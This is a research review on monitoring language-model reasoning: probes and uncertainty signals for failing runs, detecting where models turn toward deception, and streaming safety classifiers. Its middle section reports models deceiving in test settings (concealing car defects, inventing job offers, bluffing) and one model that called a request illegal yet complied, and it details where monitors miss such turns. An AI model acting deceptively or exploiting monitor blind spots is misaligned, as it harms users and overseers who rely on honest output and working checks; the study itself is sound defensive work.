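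Models also correct errors without saying so. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K problems, the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of cases. The reasoning included a correction in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B's reasoning included one much more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on the harder MATH-500.

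Silent repair was much less common when the researchers had not planted an error. On GSM8K, their figures imply that only 5% to 11% of runs whose reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion went on to give the right answer. One likely reason is that a capable model would almost never write a planted error like "3 + 4 = 6" itself, so it can easily detect the mistake, whereas natural errors occur where the model is less able to tell what is correct.

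Jia and Mu first tried to sort continuations by keywords such as "wait" and "actually". On GSM8K, the keyword rule labelled 41% of continuations as silently ignoring the planted error, while a language model acting as judge labelled 94.5% that way. The rule missed calculations in which the model carried on with the right numbers. On other questions, it counted a correction because the planted text contained one of the keywords. Among continuations in which the error had not misled the model, the share that the judge labelled as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. The split between continuations in which the model was misled and those in which it was not was far more stable, so outcomes are a better measure of recovery than wording.

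"Wait" can still prompt a correction when someone other than the model adds it. Tsui appended it after planted errors and reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B rose from 12% accuracy to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached with thinking on. But every reply in that test contained an error, so adding the word had little chance of doing harm. Theron's experiment shows the harm of raising doubt about correct steps.

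Models had more trouble recovering from the bad openings that Yang and colleagues used. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after flawed reasoning or after a full solution to an altered question raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but to at most about half of what the models achieved without the bad opening. Telling the models in the prompt to find and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

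### Training on recoveries

Whether a model corrects itself seems to depend heavily on its training examples. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the data developers use after a model's initial training on general text. The median example in ordinary instruction data had none, while the medians in two large collections of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. On GSM8K problems with an error in its own text, the model reached the right answer 36% of the time, up from at most 3%. Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned to check its work more often rather than to do better arithmetic.

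In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a range of open-weight models, including some not trained for long reasoning, corrected planted errors within a single reply. They suggest that reasoning training amplifies an ability that was already partly present.

Training on recoveries therefore raises V after planted errors, and can postpone or remove a point of no return. Its effect on recovery from natural errors is less clear, because training may also make a model better at the problems themselves. Suppose it raises the success rate from scratch from 40% to 60%, and the rate after a typical error from 10% to 15%. The error still cuts the success rate by three-quarters, so the model is no better at recovering. If the rate after an error rose to 40% instead, the model would have learned to recover.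 Testing this would require running the model from the same naturally flawed prefixes before and after training. Luo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested models that already had reasoning training, and their results suggest that much of the problem remains.

Also, only some training methods teach a model to backtrack. Samanta and colleagues describe two. SCoRe shows a model its first attempt, has it try again, and rewards improvement. ASTRO searches over possible solutions to build examples that include backtracking, trains the model to imitate them, and then applies reinforcement learning.

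Samanta and colleagues' own method backtracks only during training. The model locates the first error in a failed attempt, returns to the step before it, generates several continuations and learns from which ones succeed. Qwen2.5-14B trained this way had the best results on seven of ten benchmarks. After training, the model writes its solution without backtracking, so a monitor that counted backtracking would miss the improvement.

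## Signals that a reasoning error will persist

A model that has settled on a wrong answer can look just like one that has settled on a right answer. In both cases the answer has stopped changing, and the model may have checked and approved its work. A monitor has to tell them apart without access to the correct answer. It also has to estimate whether the error will persist, which depends on V, the chance that the model would still succeed if it continued. A detector can be good at spotting wrong answers without measuring V.

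### Uncertainty about the next token

The cheapest signals come from the probabilities that a model computes for each token. Three are common:

- Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.
- The margin, p₁ − p₂, is the gap between the two likeliest tokens, and is small when they compete closely.
- Negative log-likelihood, −ln p, is high when the model gave the token it wrote a low probability.

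The table compares a confident choice with an uncertain one, assuming that the model writes its likeliest token.

| Probabilities of three candidate tokens | Entropy | Margin | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 40%, 38%, 22% | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

These signals measure uncertainty about the next token, which may be unrelated to the answer. For example, entropy is also high when a model assigns similar probabilities to "so" and "therefore".

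Zhu and colleagues found that in failed runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, entropy rose sharply at the paragraph with the first error. The model then usually continued at length, reasoning consistently with the error. In 43.5% of failed runs, only one paragraph was invalid, so a monitor that compares each paragraph with the ones before it may have only one chance to detect the error.

They used this pattern to build an intervention called GUARD. At the start of each new paragraph, a program checks whether the first token's entropy is in the top tenth for the run so far. If so, it generates three short continuations from that point and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy: a plain one, one that begins with "Wait," and one that begins with "Let me reconsider:". With GUARD, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 59.8%.

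Much of that gain depends on a separate rule about length. Once less than a fifth of the 10,000-token budget remains, GUARD ends the reasoning if the model is about to write "Wait". Without this rule, accuracy was 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the unaided model, so the gain is weak evidence that entropy spikes identify errors. Choosing the lowest-entropy continuation also favours mistakes made with high confidence over tentative corrections.

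### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reasoning failures take two forms. In a committed failure, the model locks onto a wrong path early, and its later tokens add little information about the outcome. In a persistently uncertain failure, the model never fully settles, and the signs of failure accumulate until the end.

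They tested this on models ranging from the small Qwen3.5-2B to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with problems in mathematics, science and programming. For each run, they computed the mean and maximum of five uncertainty signals, including the three above, over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and over the full text. They then used a simple classifier to predict failure from each length of text, and measured its performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC of about the failure rate, so 0.4 is good if 10% of runs fail but no better than guessing if 40% do.

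If failures are committed, the score should rise as the text gets longer, peak, and then fall. If uncertainty persists, the full text should always give the best score. Thoria and colleagues classed 14 of 23 pairs of model and problem set, some split by difficulty, as committed and the other nine as persistently uncertain. The score moved in the predicted direction in all 14 committed pairs and six of the nine uncertain ones, or 20 of 23 overall.

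This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers classified each pair using the same curve they then tested. A pair counted as committed if at least one early length beat the full text, so all 14 were bound to pass. The best of six lengths will also often beat the full text by chance. The average advantage in the committed pairs was only 0.013. The effect was clearer in some cases, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, where the first 256 tokens gave a PR-AUC of 0.430 and the full text 0.374.

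Thoria and colleagues use "commitment point" to mean the early length of text at which a detector works best across a whole dataset, so it does not show when any single run goes wrong. If one run goes wrong at token 60 and another at token 900, both have the same commitment point, which may be 512 tokens.

The inverted U can also arise without any commitment. Suppose 20 uncertain tokens in a run have an entropy of 1.0 and every other token has 0.1. The uncertain stretch raises the average over the first 256 tokens from 0.10 to 0.17, but it raises the average over 2,048 tokens to only 0.11. Averaging over more tokens weakens the signal, whatever the model is doing. The maximum does not weaken in this way, though a later spike can hide an earlier one.

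Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, tracked individual runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that accepts images, on multiple-choice questions about pictures. They scored the answer options before the model's written reasoning began and after each quarter of it. Among runs that ended wrong, the right option was slightly ahead on average at the start, at 0.285 to 0.268. After the first quarter, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead.

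The turning point varied between runs, although the average makes it look early and shared. The eventual wrong answer had taken a lasting lead by the midpoint in only 33.8% of errors. The wrong option also had to take the lead at some stage, because the researchers had selected runs that ended wrong.

### Probes for correctness

Activations contain more information than token probabilities, and several groups have trained probes on them to predict whether an answer is correct. (A probe for settled answers predicts only whether the answer will change.) In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of open-weight models into passages that each contained an intermediate answer, and used a probe to predict whether that answer was correct. Like a forced answer, the prediction shows only whether the run would be right if it stopped there. On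 AIME competition problems, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, a 2026 Microsoft study by Sun, Dong and colleagues, used a model's activations to predict whether its final answer would be correct. The researchers recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B just before each numbered step of its solutions to GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Between the first two steps, the activations moved almost equally far in correct and incorrect solutions. The clearest difference came between the last step and the final answer, where they moved about 12% less in incorrect solutions. Probes that used these late activations reached an AUROC of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.63 for early ones. Features based on token probabilities reached 0.77, and the number of steps alone reached 0.65.

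The strongest signal came when the model had finished reasoning and was about to answer. It was useful for deciding whether to accept the answer, but it came too late to save any of the work. It was also less precise than its AUROC might suggest. When Sun and colleagues used it to choose runs for further reasoning, it flagged 12.3% of them, or about 162, and only 90 of those were wrong. Adding another step corrected 26 of the 90 but made 14 correct answers wrong.

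Both groups also tested their probes on tasks not used in training. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on GSM8K.

| Study and model | On GSM8K | On other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.82 | 0.80 on MATH, 0.69 on AIME, 0.56 on logic puzzles |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on the exam questions of MMLU, 0.60 on GSM8K without a required format |

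Probes transfer between similar mathematics problems but do poorly beyond them. The last figure in the table is the most worrying for practical use, because the questions were of the same kind and only the layout of the solutions had changed. The logic puzzles were hard even for a probe trained on them, which reached only 0.67. A fixed alarm threshold transfers worse than the probe's ranking does. On AIME, the probabilities from Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K probe were off by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 5 on GSM8K.

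A high AUROC can also come from recognising hard problems. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting from Qwen2.5-3B's activations whether its reasoning on MATH-500 succeeds, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five samples and 0.68 for the probability of the text. Results for other models ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 on held-out problems. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-3B, activations from the first step alone gave 0.79, almost as high as the score from the full reasoning in that test. The paper concludes that the activations encode from the first step whether the reasoning will succeed.

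A simpler explanation is that the probe detects the problem's difficulty. Comparing several attempts at the same problem can separate these explanations, because the difficulty stays constant. Yuan and colleagues generated 12 attempts per problem and used the probe to select the best. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the selected attempt was correct 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, selecting with the probe did slightly worse than choosing at random.

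The probe's error score partly reflects the attempt itself. On 18 problems that the smaller model solved only sometimes, wrong attempts received an average error score of 0.48 and correct ones 0.28. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, correct attempts scored higher than wrong ones, but with only 14 problems the difference could easily be chance. Knowing that a problem is hard helps someone decide whether to use a stronger model, but it doesn't show when a particular run went wrong.

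### Whether probes recognise a lost run

The most direct test of probes as detectors of a point of no return comes from Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. For each failed run, they estimated V at about every second step, mostly from eight continuations and sometimes from 16. They then sorted the failures by whether V ever rose above 0.1:

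- In a capability gap, V was never above 0.1, even before the reasoning began.
- In a run lost partway, V started above 0.1 but stayed at or below it from some later step.
- In a near miss, V was still above 0.1 at the end of the reasoning, although the run's own answer was wrong.

Of the 22,877 failed runs used for training with the smaller model, 55% were classed as capability gaps, 39% as lost partway and 5% as near misses. A probe trained on final answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only text features, such as length and how often the text contained checking and backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77, so the probe's use of activations added little.

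The probe was also worst at detecting the errors that persist. At the end of the reasoning, it rated 81% of the larger model's lost runs and 80% of its capability gaps as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of its near misses. This is probably because the model still wavers between answers in a near miss but has settled on one in a lost run. A monitor using this probe would flag about half of the runs that might succeed if the model tried the ending again, but only about one in five of those that need more of the reasoning removed.

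By contrast, a probe trained on V itself, using the success rates of the continuations, separated lost runs from near misses with an AUROC of 0.91. This is encouraging, but the test included only failed runs that had once been recoverable, and a live monitor could not identify those runs in advance. The probe's estimates of V at individual steps also had a larger average error than always predicting zero would have had.

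None of the individual probes located the point of no return better than a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through a run. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this rule came within two steps of the measured point in 46.9% of runs. A probe trained specifically for the task did so in 46.3%, even though it had access to the whole run, including everything after that point. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups.

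Noise in the labels may explain part of the probe's failure, since V could be about 0.3 even when all eight continuations fail. The researchers also recorded some activations at the wrong position in the text. A better probe might therefore succeed.

The measured points of no return came at a median of 70% of the way through the smaller model's runs and 75% through the larger one's. The first errors that Zhu and colleagues marked came much earlier, mostly in the first 30%, which would leave a long period in which a model could still recover. But the two studies used different models and problems, and the late figures may be partly an artefact. Subhnil and colleagues limited each continuation to 4,096 tokens, although the original runs could use about 16,000, so continuations from early steps may have run out of tokens before reaching an answer. The study would then have counted runs that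 were lost early as capability gaps, leaving mostly late cases among the runs lost partway.

### Errors that every sample repeats

The hardest error to detect is one that a model makes confidently every time. Suppose the model in the seating example always treats the round table as a row. It gives each token it picks a high probability, so entropy is low and margins are wide. Fifteen fresh attempts all give 480. These signals would look the same on an easy problem that the model solves correctly every time.

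Repeated sampling cannot distinguish a model that has settled on the right answer from one that has settled on a wrong answer, because it measures only which answers the model tends to give. If all continuations agree, V, the probability of reaching the correct answer, is close to either 0 or 1. A monitor on a live task can't tell which, because it lacks the answer key that researchers use to estimate V. Drawing 150 samples instead of 15 would make it more certain that the model repeats its answer, but would not make that answer more likely to be right.

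In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used short science and trivia questions to measure how common self-consistent errors are and how hard they are to detect. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's standard answer was wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all meant the same thing. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors.

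Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and treats disagreement as a sign of error. In tests, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. It can do worse than guessing because a model's correct answers sometimes vary a little between samples, while these wrong answers do not. Probes on the model's activations did better, at 0.75 to 0.86, but scored only 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

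Agreement between runs is still useful when errors vary from run to run. On graduate-level science questions, Thoria and colleagues found that agreement among 15 runs predicted failure with a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for uncertainty signals from a single run. This held even for Gemma 4 31B, whose failures on those questions they had classed as committed. A model can evidently commit to a wrong path early in each run but take a different path each time, so early commitment doesn't prove that sampling will fail.

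A second model can help detect errors that a model makes consistently, because it often does not make the same ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model and combined probes on both models' activations. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Larger second models from a different family helped most.

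Comparing two models' answers could expose errors that one model makes consistently. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly every time, gives the same wrong answer every time to 10, and gives varying answers to the other 20. Checking whether its repeated answers match would flag the 20 but accept the 10 consistent errors along with the 70 correct answers. If a second model repeats only one of those 10 errors, comparing the two models' answers would expose the other nine. If the second model also gives different answers to 5% of the 70 questions the first gets right, the comparison would add three or four false alarms. Models trained on similar data may share more errors, in which case the comparison would catch fewer.

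The evidence can also come from the task itself. In Pan and colleagues' runs that ended in a wrong answer, replacing the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated one lowered the right option's final score by 0.074 on average and the wrong option's by only 0.015. The picture still supported the right answer after the written reasoning had begun to favor a wrong one. Pan and colleagues then shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the picture as it gave its answer, without changing the reasoning. On five benchmarks, this corrected between 7.2% and 17.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers and made between 1.4% and 3.4% of its right answers wrong.

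For the seating problem, a short program could list every arrangement, merge those that differ only by a rotation and count 72. But if the same model writes that program after making its mistake, it may again fail to merge the rotations, and the program would then return 480 as well.

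## Early signs of deceptive or harmful output

A run can do everything the user asked and still end badly if the model lies to do it or writes something harmful. For deception, the useful quantity is the chance that a run continued from the current prefix ends in a deceptive act. Merrill and Srivastava estimated this deception rate by resampling after individual sentences of a model's reasoning, a method they call counterfactual localization.

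### Where the chance of deception jumps

In five purpose-built settings, a program with access to the hidden facts can check whether an act is deceptive, so no person has to judge it.

| Setting | What the model does | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Plays cards face down and announces their rank | A card does not match the announced rank |
| Maze Guide | Directs an explorer who sees only part of the maze, and earns money for each instruction | The direction is not on a shortest path |
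| Investment Advisor | Recommends a product to an investor and earns commission | The product pays the highest commission but has the lowest expected return and the highest volatility |
| Car Sales | Answers a buyer's questions about a car with known defects | The model chooses to conceal the defect |
| Offer Negotiation | Replies to a job offer | The model claims a higher offer that it does not have |

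The prompts never tell the model to deceive, but some come close. Some tell the maze guide to keep the explorer in the maze longer, and others make the car seller choose between two listed actions, disclosing or concealing the defect. The settings therefore measure when a model takes up a deceptive option that the prompt makes attractive. They are little evidence of how often a model would come up with deception on its own.

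Merrill and Srivastava used four open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They collected 100,000 reasoning traces, half of them deceptive. In each trace, they estimated the deception rate after each of 14 or 15 selected sentences, using 50 continuations per estimate. A search procedure selected the sentences, concentrating on the part of the trace where the rate rose most. They call a boundary between sentences a deceptive commitment juncture if the rate rises by more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next, and an honest one if it falls by more than 0.3.

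In one Bluff trace, the model was still weighing tactics when it wrote that waiting longer might be beneficial. The next sentence began "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is", and the deception rate jumped. People can often see such shifts. When paid annotators read 100 traces that stopped just before the juncture, the majority predicted deception in 26% of them. With the next sentence included, the majority predicted it in 79%.

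Most deceptive traces from three of the four models contain no deceptive juncture:

| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Average position in the trace | Honest traces with an honest juncture |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58% | 67% | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41% | 58% | 34% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16% | 57% | 71% |

A trace can lack a juncture because the rate climbs in small steps, or because it was high from the start. The second reason probably explains many of GPT-OSS-20B's traces. If a model is already 90% likely to deceive before it writes anything, the rate has little room to rise in a deceptive trace but must fall a long way in an honest one, which would produce the pattern in the last row. The pattern is even clearer when the same model acts as an investment advisor, where 2% of deceptive traces had a deceptive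 juncture and 79% of honest traces had an honest juncture. A monitor that detects only sudden turns towards deception would miss such runs, which needed intervention before the reasoning began.

A juncture is also not a point of no return. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 counts as a juncture, but four in ten continuations from there would still end honestly. The search may also have missed some junctures, because it tested only a fraction of the 43 to 70 sentences in an average trace.

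The labels are weakest in Maze Guide, where any move off the shortest path counts as deception, even if the model just made a mistake. The prompt lists the shortest directions, but a small model can still misuse them. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had its highest share of junctures in this setting, at 82%. Excluding Maze Guide changes the range across models from 16%–58% to 16%–52%, so the main finding doesn't depend on this setting. In all five settings, the labels are based on what the model did and don't show whether it intended to deceive or cause harm.

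### Predicting a juncture in an unfamiliar setting

Building the corpus took about six weeks on 24 GPUs, so nobody could monitor a live run this way. Merrill and Srivastava therefore trained classifiers to recognise a juncture from the trace so far. They trained on four settings and tested on the fifth, because a deployed monitor will encounter situations its developers did not foresee.

Word features did about as well as guessing on this test, with an AUROC for deceptive junctures between 0.47 and 0.54. This makes sense because the vocabulary of a card game has little in common with that of a car sale. Activations reached 0.65 to 0.71, and attention features, which measure how much weight the model gives to each earlier part of the text, reached 0.64 to 0.73. The most useful attention features tracked whether the model was attending to the current sentence or to earlier context, and how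 sharply that balance had shifted. The best classifier for each model scored between 0.71 and 0.76, usually by combining attention and activations.

These scores are well above chance but too low for an alarm that checks every sentence. At an AUROC of 0.7, a juncture outscores 70% of other sentences on average. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces average 43 sentences, so about 13 ordinary sentences in a typical trace would score higher than the juncture.

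If the scores of junctures and of other sentences follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 5% of the other sentences, the classifier would catch about 18% of junctures and raise about two false alarms per trace. In 1,000 traces, where half are deceptive and 58% of the deceptive ones contain one juncture, it would catch about 53 of 291 junctures and raise about 2,150 false alarms. About one alarm in 40 would be correct, or about one in 30 with this model's actual best score of 0.755. Deception is presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in this corpus, so an even smaller share of alarms would be correct there. A classifier like this could at most be used to choose where to apply a slower and more accurate check.

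### Changing the model's course

Merrill and Srivastava also used Bluff traces to test whether particular attention heads, small components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one, help cause the turn to deception. They took the prefix just before a deceptive sentence, found an honest continuation of the same prefix, and copied the chosen heads' activations from the honest version into the deceptive one. They then measured how much less likely the model was to write the original deceptive sentence.

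Replacing the activations of 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of the total, was enough to lower the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence by 46% to 75% in Bluff, and by 31% to 77% in the four settings not used to choose the heads. Replacing random sets of heads usually had an effect below 15%, though it reached about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B.

The result shows that the same few heads matter across quite different situations, but it is weaker evidence that they carry anything specific to deception. The test measures the probability of one exact sentence, and a model could express the same lie in other words. Activations from unrelated deceptive sentences worked less well, but those sentences came from different traces, so they differed in subject as well as in honesty. A stricter comparison would use a differently worded deceptive continuation of the same prefix.

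The steering experiment avoids this problem by counting how often the model deceived. The researchers averaged the difference between honest and deceptive activations at the chosen heads, and added it while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generated the 50 tokens after a prefix. Across ten prefixes from each setting, the deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average, with a drop in all five settings. Merrill and Srivastava regard this drop as a lower bound on the effect of steering, because they stopped steering after 50 tokens and the model could return to deception afterward.

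Steering also had an advantage in this experiment, because resampling had already located the juncture. A live monitor would have to find it with a classifier whose alarms are usually false. All the prefixes had high deception rates, so the experiment did not measure how often steering spoils a run that would otherwise have been honest.

### Unsafe answers from partial reasoning

Refusal is easier to study than deception because the request shows what a safe model should do. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the answer would be safe. The reasoning can mislead a reader. For example, one model described a request as illegal and noted that it should not respond, then gave instructions anyway.

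They compared a linear probe on activations with several monitors that read the text. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is 100 for a perfect detector. For the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B, the probe did best on all three sets of requests:

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the rate of safe answers | 27 | 24 | 33 |
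| ModernBERT, a small text classifier trained for the task | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the reasoning | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Linear probe on activations | 69 | 71 | 74 |

In a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

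The probe's lead is less general than it appears from these figures. F1 is measured at a single threshold. On PR-AUC, which covers all thresholds, text classifiers tied the probe at 53 on one of the five models and beat it 61 to 54 on another. The text monitors were 2025 models, and newer ones may interpret reasoning better. The five reasoning models had been trained on mathematics and science without further safety training, so their reasoning may be less predictive of their answers than that of models trained to reason about safety.

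The probe could make predictions before the reasoning ended, but less accurately. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues consider about half the reasoning necessary for a reliable prediction. Much of the early signal must come from the request, since a probe given no reasoning did much better than guessing.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found an even earlier signal. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, a probe at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. They then cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled eight answers from each shortened version. The answers agreed almost as closely as they would if 95% always made the same choice between refusing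 and complying. Apparent changes of mind in the text were a poor sign that the outcome was still open, since about 74% of the swings between refusing and complying came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already went one way.

These answers seem to have been forced when the reasoning was cut off, so they don't rule out that more reasoning would have changed the decision. Ri and colleagues found more direct support for the conclusion in a separate comparison with reasoning switched off entirely. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where reasoning changed decisions, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

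Deception junctures appear late and refusal decisions early, even though both studies included GPT-OSS-20B. The choice of data explains much of this difference. Ri and colleagues compared different requests, many of which a model will nearly always refuse or nearly always answer, so a probe can do well by recognising the request. Merrill and Srivastava paired one honest and one deceptive trace from each situation. Both traces start from the same prompt, so a probe on the prompt can't tell them apart, and any difference must arise during the reasoning.

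### Classifiers that read the output as it appears

When the text itself is harmful, a monitor can look for the harm directly. A streaming classifier scores each token or sentence as the model writes it and can stop the output midway. Training one requires labels for where the harm begins. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers, gets these labels by resampling. Several language models continue the response from each token, and the token is a candidate if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial. The candidate is kept only if another model classifies the text up to that point as unsafe.

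Because of that last condition, a streaming classifier trained on these labels learns to recognise harm that has begun, so it is not an early-warning system. Suppose a response to a harmful request begins "Certainly, here are the steps". Nearly every continuation may be harmful, which makes this close to a point of no return, but the label is "safe" because the words themselves are harmless. The developers added the condition because resampling alone flagged harmless tokens because of what followed them.

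How quickly a streaming classifier flags an unsafe response depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, compared three of these classifiers on 813 unsafe responses. They set each threshold to flag either 5% or 1% of a separate set of safe responses, then measured the median delay from the start of the unsafe passage to the flag. The added time is for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, writing with about 2,000 tokens of context.

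| Classifier | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model | 85%, after 7 tokens | 61%, after 17 tokens | 86% |
| SingProbe, a probe on the writing model's activations | 72%, after 7 tokens | 49%, after 12 tokens | 1.6% |
| ToRA, an add-on that shares most of the writing model's computation | 84%, after 5 tokens | 60%, after 8 tokens | 3.5% |

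These false-alarm rates apply to whole responses, so they are much stricter than a 5% rate per sentence. On safe responses from another dataset, the thresholds set for a 5% rate produced false alarms on 8.6% of responses for Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8.3% for ToRA and 4.8% for SingProbe. ToRA's scores also confirm that it detects harm after it begins instead of predicting it. The median of its highest score was 0.002 before the unsafe passage and 0.984 after the passage began.

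A classifier that judges finished responses well may judge partial ones poorly. When Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA only on the ends of responses, it caught 20% of unsafe responses during generation, compared with 84% after training on positions throughout the text. Its accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found the opposite failure when they applied a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete responses to partial ones. It wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless responses, while a version trained for partial text flagged 2.3% of them and still caught 97% of the harmful ones.

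Their monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of the text on average. Harmful words in their data were spread fairly evenly from beginning to end, so a user could already have read some by then. The operator can choose how many suspicious tokens the monitor must detect before it stops the output. Raising this number from one to ten increased precision from about 84% to 98% but reduced recall from about 99% to 91%.

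Topic can matter more than any of these settings. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms on 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam set but on 26% of graduate-level ones, where legitimate technical content is harder to tell from dangerous content. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer of these false alarms.

The delay before a user sees the text depends on how the program schedules its checks. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks chunks of about ten tokens and takes 36 milliseconds per chunk. If the model waits for every check, a response of 16 chunks takes 576 milliseconds longer. If the model writes the next chunk while the classifier checks the previous one, the total delay is 36 milliseconds, because even a fast model takes over 60 milliseconds to write a chunk. *ADTGuard* (2026), which checks every token, reports an added 2.33 milliseconds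 per token with an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 12% of the total time.

Developers can also combine checks that use little compute with checks that use more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a probe scores everything and passes uncertain cases to a language model. Probes may be accurate enough to do much of the checking. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations stopped almost as many attacks as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, with both set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

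### Training a model to abandon harmful text

A streaming classifier can stop an unsafe response, but the user is left with a fragment. Developers can instead train the model to abandon the response and start again. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) describes a model trained to produce a special reset token after beginning an unsafe response, then write a safe one from scratch. The unsafe text stayed in the model's context, where it could help the model avoid repeating the mistake, but the program removed it before the user saw the result. The model could reset once per response, and its second attempt was almost always safe.

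Restarting a long response is wasteful if only one sentence needs replacing. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets the model return to any earlier point and replace only the faulty passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) simplifies this by having the model output the type of violation and how far back to go.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that current reasoning models rarely explore unsafe lines of thought, but when their reasoning did become harmful, their answers tended to become harmful too. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes RECAP, a method for training models to recover from flawed reasoning. It starts some of the model's reasoning with flawed text and uses reinforcement learning to reward a safe and helpful answer. The trained models reflected on their reasoning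 more often and stayed safe even after repeated attempts to override it.

Like planted arithmetic errors, RECAP's flawed openings are synthetic, so a model may recover from them more easily than from its own mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier work largely ignored which unsafe states a model should learn to recover from.

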